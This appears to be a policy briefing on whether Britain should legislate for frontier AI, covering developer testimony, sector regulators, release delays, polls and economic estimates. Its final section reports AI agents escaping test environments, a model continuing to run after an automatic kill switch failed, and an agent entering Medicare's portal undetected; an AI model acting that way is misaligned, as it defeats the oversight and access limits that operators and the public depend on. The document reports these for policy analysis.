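Ministers have been clearer about his superintelligence bill. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get far without government support. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was scheduled for 13 November.

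The government gave its fullest answer to calls for a general AI Act before either committee reported. Baroness Lloyd, then a technology minister, defended the sector-led approach in the Lords on 4 June and said the government had asked 19 regulators in January for plans to enable safe AI innovation. Lord Holmes asked her what would happen in a field with no competent regulator, as is the case for frontier models.

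The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its reply to the business committee is due around 18 January 2027. The committee also asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 presidency within three months, including what they would seek on access to models, incident reporting and high-risk releases. Burnham's four guardrails of 30 November covered some of these issues at the international level, but not the committee's request for a British regulator.

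## The arguments for and against new rules

Ministers and the two select committees agree that frontier models carry serious risks, but disagree about whether a British Act would reduce those risks and what it would cost. The companies the Act would bind also disagree on these questions.

### The developers' evidence of 13 October

In October 2026, the business committee asked four developers whether AI safety needed binding law. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reported that Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said yes, because voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted an international convention and some compulsory elements, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said his company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta was glad that Britain already had sector regulators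 to build on.

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told *Wired* that he wanted the hearing to expose these differences and to show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. The hearing did expose the differences, but they alone do not prove that self-regulation is untrustworthy, because companies can disagree about legislation and still run careful tests.

Duff Gordon cited the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that OpenAI took safety seriously. The model "didn't refuse enough", he said in LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, but it also set the standard and judged whether the model met it. Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith said they would stop a model if British intelligence or the AI Security Institute gave them convincing evidence of danger. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych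 modeli AI*, they added that they do not always control a model that another company hosts. A law that relied on the developer to switch off its model would therefore need to cover hosting companies too.

Two of the world's leading developers have asked for regulation, which weakens the claim that the industry could not cope with it. They also have a stake in how Parliament writes it. OpenAI wants national rules aimed at the largest developers, with independent assessments. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than their rivals. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, suspected "moat digging" when developers lobbied for rules while seeking an exemption from competition law.

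Developers' general support for regulation matters less than which rules they would accept. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling in October for a "lighter touch regulatory stance". Incident reporting, the duty Duff Gordon put first, is one of the easiest for a developer to accept. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that his November essay on legislation included audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

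### Political parties and trade bodies

The government's position is that it will legislate if it has to. Narayan said in August that ministers cared more about safety outcomes than about any particular mechanism, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He has not said what would show that the voluntary arrangements had failed.

Support for legislation comes from both sides of the Commons. The Conservatives outlined conditional rules for developers while in government, and in opposition their technology spokesman tried to add AI failures to the reporting duties in the cyber security bill. In their 2024 manifestos, the Liberal Democrats promised a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors, and the Greens promised a precautionary approach aligned with Europe. The business committee, which has seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members,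 wants a bill, although its members do not speak for their parties.

The trade body techUK welcomed the Conservatives' white paper in 2023, including its decision to regulate AI according to context, and asked the government to build up regulators' expertise. Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, has concentrated on getting more businesses to use AI. Its deputy director, Vinous Ali, gave evidence in June, published in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). She wanted "the right sort of safety nets and guardrails" for new founders, but specifically suggested tax credits for adopting AI and closer links between start-ups and large companies. A law confined to frontier developers would not regulate most of Startup Coalition's members, but it could still affect them if it delayed the models they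 build on or raised their price.

### Knowledge of the sector

The government's main argument is that sector regulators best understand the risks in their own fields, and Meta and Microsoft broadly agree. In Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, Sherman of Meta called the British strategy "thoughtful and sensible", and Ginny Badanes of Microsoft called it a sensible start. Several regulators had also told the human rights committee that a lack of resources held them back more than a lack of powers.

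The Joint Committee on Human Rights replied that responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For the hospital summaries, that is the developer, but no sector regulator can order it to repair its model. The regulators' evidence does not settle the matter, because a medicines regulator can accurately say that it has enough power over medical devices without having considered who should supervise an AI agent that escapes from a test in California.

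Sector knowledge does not always produce clear rules. The financial regulators are among the best-funded and most experienced in the country. The Treasury Committee accepted that prescriptive regulation is difficult when technology changes quickly, but complained that the regulators' approach gave firms "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI, according to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*.

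The existing regulators' knowledge of their sectors is a good reason to keep them, but it has little bearing on whether frontier models need a regulator of their own.

### Laws that go out of date

An AI statute could become obsolete soon after it took effect. A compute threshold, for example, becomes less useful as training methods improve. The EU wrote its rules before anyone fully understood the harms. Dr Trein, a researcher quoted in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, said the EU had built something too heavy and politically costly to adjust easily. American states have mostly waited for a problem to appear and then passed narrower laws, which other states can copy if they work.

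Waiting for a problem to appear before legislating makes sense for something like election deepfakes, where legislators can learn from the first cases. It makes less sense for an open-weight model that helps people build weapons, because legislators can't recall the model once it has been released.

Supporters of legislation usually answer that Parliament can put lasting duties in an Act and leave details to secondary legislation. For example, an Act might require developers to report serious incidents, while regulations set the compute threshold and define an incident. Ministers could then revise the threshold in months instead of waiting for a new bill.

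The drawback is weak scrutiny, since Parliament can usually only accept or reject regulations. The Commons last rejected regulations in 1979, according to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament. The AI agent clause and section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act already leave important questions for ministers to settle by regulation. A future government could also use broad powers to weaken the rules without passing another Act.

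Parliament can reduce this problem by writing the main definitions into the Act, making regulations expire unless both Houses renew them, or requiring ministers to publish a draft and consider committees' comments before the final vote. These steps take time, so Parliament might reserve them for the larger decisions, such as which companies to regulate, and let ministers change the technical tests more quickly.

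Another way to keep a law current is to write a general duty. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable, and it has applied to industrial robots and software that its drafters never saw. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, one of five approaches it thought the government should combine. Such a duty would stay current but be vague at first. Employers can learn what is reasonably practicable from fifty years of guidance and court cases, but the developer of a frontier model would have almost none.

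### Foreign developers and delayed models

Most leading developers are American or Chinese. Critics of new rules say these companies would ignore a British law or keep their models out of Britain, leaving the country less safe and less competitive.

A Chinese laboratory that publishes its models for free is the best example of a developer that might ignore the law. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, argues that Chinese open models are catching up with the leading closed ones but have weaker safeguards, which Western regulators can do little about. If so, British rules would apply to the more cautious companies but not to some of the least cautious. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell to British customers and told MPs that they would respond to British evidence. A law that applies to them would be worth having even if it did not reach every developer.

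The more serious concern is that new rules could delay access to AI models. Elle Smith argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and needs quick access to foreign models, partly for defence. She gives the example of a weakness that OpenAI's tools helped uncover in October in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used by 70% of websites. British organisations that got such tools later than attackers would be at a disadvantage. As evidence, Smith cites the Centre for the Governance of AI's (GovAI) study of delayed releases.

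GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares access in the United States with access in the EU and Britain, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or missing release. In Britain, the companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases (about 26 models), and in the EU they delayed or withheld 11% (about 41).

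The researchers identified 68 cases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially when companies trained on personal data, and it affected images, audio and video more than text. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 15% in Britain and 26% in the EU.

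Britain had no AI law during those eight years, so its 7% cannot measure the effect of one. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU does not measure the effect of the EU AI Act either. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, but the researchers thought the EU's figure was higher because its regulators enforced those laws more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. If the researchers are right, a British AI regulator could reduce delays under a new law by publishing clear guidance early.

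The study also gives less support to Smith's claim that regulation "is already delaying" British access. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Britain or the EU. Britain never waited for the model then ranked highest on an independent index of capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked highest, but European developers could build on it as soon as American ones could.

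These figures could mislead in either direction. A percentage of releases gives a minor image feature the same weight as the best model of the year. Companies do not always explain a delay, and when they do, they may prefer to blame regulation than admit that a product is not ready. The study left out Chinese and smaller developers and had not been formally peer reviewed. It also counted the harm from delays but not any benefit to the people whose data the law protected.

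John Lidiard, one of the authors, asked policymakers to consider delays when they design AI regulation, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026). That is reasonable advice for a British bill. A duty to report incidents need not delay a release, whereas a rule that a regulator must first approve every model almost certainly would.

The GovAI researchers suggested that American national security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does. US export controls had already led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos, and Britain cannot remove such controls by declining to regulate.

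### Growth and trust

People on both sides claim that their policy would help the economy. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that resilience did not require "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". The business committee believes that Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

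The committee estimated the gain from AI at up to £400 billion. It took an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, and applied the top of that range to the present size of the economy. An extra 1.3% is worth £38 billion a year, which implies an economy of about £2.92 trillion. Compounded over ten years, the gain is £2.92 trillion × (1.013^10 − 1), or about £400 billion, so the committee's arithmetic is right.

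The same calculation at the bottom of the range gives a much smaller figure:

| Extra productivity growth | Extra output in the first year | Extra annual output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 percentage points a year | £12 billion | £119 billion |
| 1.3 percentage points a year | £38 billion | £400 billion |

The lower figure is less than a third of the one the committee published. Both assume that people work as many hours in total as they do now. If AI put many of them out of work, output would rise by less than output per hour. More importantly, neither figure includes an estimate of what regulation would add or take away, so a minister who opposes a bill could quote the £400 billion as easily as the committee did.

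The evidence that regulation deters investment is also thin. ITPro's *UK firms are pulling ahead of EU competitors in the AI race* reported a survey in which one in five British chief executives said they had cancelled an AI project because of regulatory uncertainty, compared with a third in Germany and four in ten in France. Dataiku, which sells AI software, published the survey and credited Britain's clearer rules for the difference. But the question was about uncertainty, which a well-written law can reduce. The survey also cannot separate the effect of AI regulation from other differences between the three countries.

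Evidence from small businesses partly supports the case for trust. Paul Wilson of the Federation of Small Businesses told the Business and Trade Committee that 55% of small firms were knowingly using AI, but 27% worried about how to use it securely, ethically and responsibly. He described a fashion business that gave up designing T-shirts with AI because it could not tell whether the design would belong to the customer, the AI company or itself. Clearer copyright rules and guidance would settle who owns such designs, but a law on frontier models would not.

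In her June 2026 speech at the AI Adoption Summit, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that trust was "absolutely critical to adoption". She offered government support for firms that check AI products and promised to remove regulatory barriers. Ali was more sceptical that policy alone could win people's trust, and thought it would come mainly from using AI in schools, jobcentres and the NHS. Nobody in this debate has measured how much faster British firms would adopt AI if Parliament regulated its developers.

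### Opinion surveys

British adults generally favour AI regulation in polls. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people across the UK in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation from a list of options, up from 62% in the previous survey two years earlier.

In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI, 87% said they would support a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, and 60% would ban the development of AI "smarter" than humans. The sample was sound, but the question about proving safety did not mention cost or delay, which makes people more likely to agree. The answers show a strong preference for putting the burden of proof on developers, but not how many people would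 accept waiting six months for a new model.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI quickly, surveyed about 3,700 adults with the polling company Ipsos in 2025. The most common reason people gave for not using AI, chosen by 38%, was that they did not trust what it produced. The institute saw this as an obstacle to growth and wanted sector regulators to have the powers and skills to oversee AI properly. That position is closer to the government's than to the business committee's. Checking whether a chatbot could design a virus might not increase trust among people who distrust it because it invents facts.

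All three surveys took place before the incidents of summer 2026. Ali told MPs in June 2026 that public attitudes to AI were "taking a bit of a nosedive", even though a forthcoming poll by her organisation found that 65% of people thought a strong economy needed a strong technology sector.

### Rules that already bind the same companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must already comply with the EU's and California's laws, so a British Act might add paperwork without making the models safer. Badanes told MPs that fragmentation was a bigger problem than a lack of activity, and worried that many different approaches could distract from the risks. Sherman said that Meta does not build separate models for different countries. If so, a safety improvement that one government requires may benefit users everywhere, including in Britain.

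But Britain cannot enforce foreign laws or rely on seeing what companies disclose under them. If an agent escapes in California, the developer reports it to the state, which has no duty to pass the report to the British government. And companies do not always comply. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin checked whether developers had published the summaries of training data that the EU requires. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. These failures of transparency do not show that the companies neglected their safety tests, but they are a reason not to assume that a foreign law protects British users.

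How much work new rules would duplicate depends on how Parliament writes the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, found that governments broadly agreed on regulating frontier models, but that differences over definitions and scope had often held up legislation. Britain could avoid adding to these differences by using California's definition of a frontier developer and accepting the risk framework and incident form that companies already prepare for California.

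### Risks that may not wait

The most urgent argument for legislation is that AI is becoming more dangerous faster than governments are preparing for it. Fladgate reports that in September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed that agents had escaped from test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

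Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, gave his annual speech on threats on 13 October, while the developers were testifying. He said the misuse of AI that worried him most was its potential to help create biological weapons, though this had not yet happened. Escaped agents and AI-assisted cyber attacks have been documented, but an AI-designed weapon and a loss of control over superhuman systems are still forecasts. Many of the thousands of incidents may also have been trivial.

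In reply, a government spokesperson said that no country can tackle these risks alone, as Nina Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Ministers also point to defences that do not need an Act. Narayan said that a central monitoring service had cut the time government bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Faster fixes will protect the public sector sooner than any bill could, whoever made the attacker's model, but they do not make developers supervise their own agents.

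A reporting duty could also fail if it is badly designed. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, pointed out that an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, months before anyone detected and disclosed it. He therefore wanted compulsory reporting to come with a duty to monitor agents' activity.

The slow pace of legislation can be used to argue both for and against new rules. The government published its plan for online safety in April 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. An opponent could say that an AI Act on the same timetable would arrive too late for the systems that now cause concern. But a six-year process is also a reason to start early, particularly as the institute's directors have warned that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear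 only after it has begun.

If the warnings prove exaggerated, a duty to report break-ins will have taken up some staff time at a few large companies. A ban on whole lines of research would be far more burdensome and could stop useful defensive work, so it needs stronger evidence. Parliament could pass a short Act on reporting and inspection first. The Online Safety Act took so long partly because it tried to cover so much.
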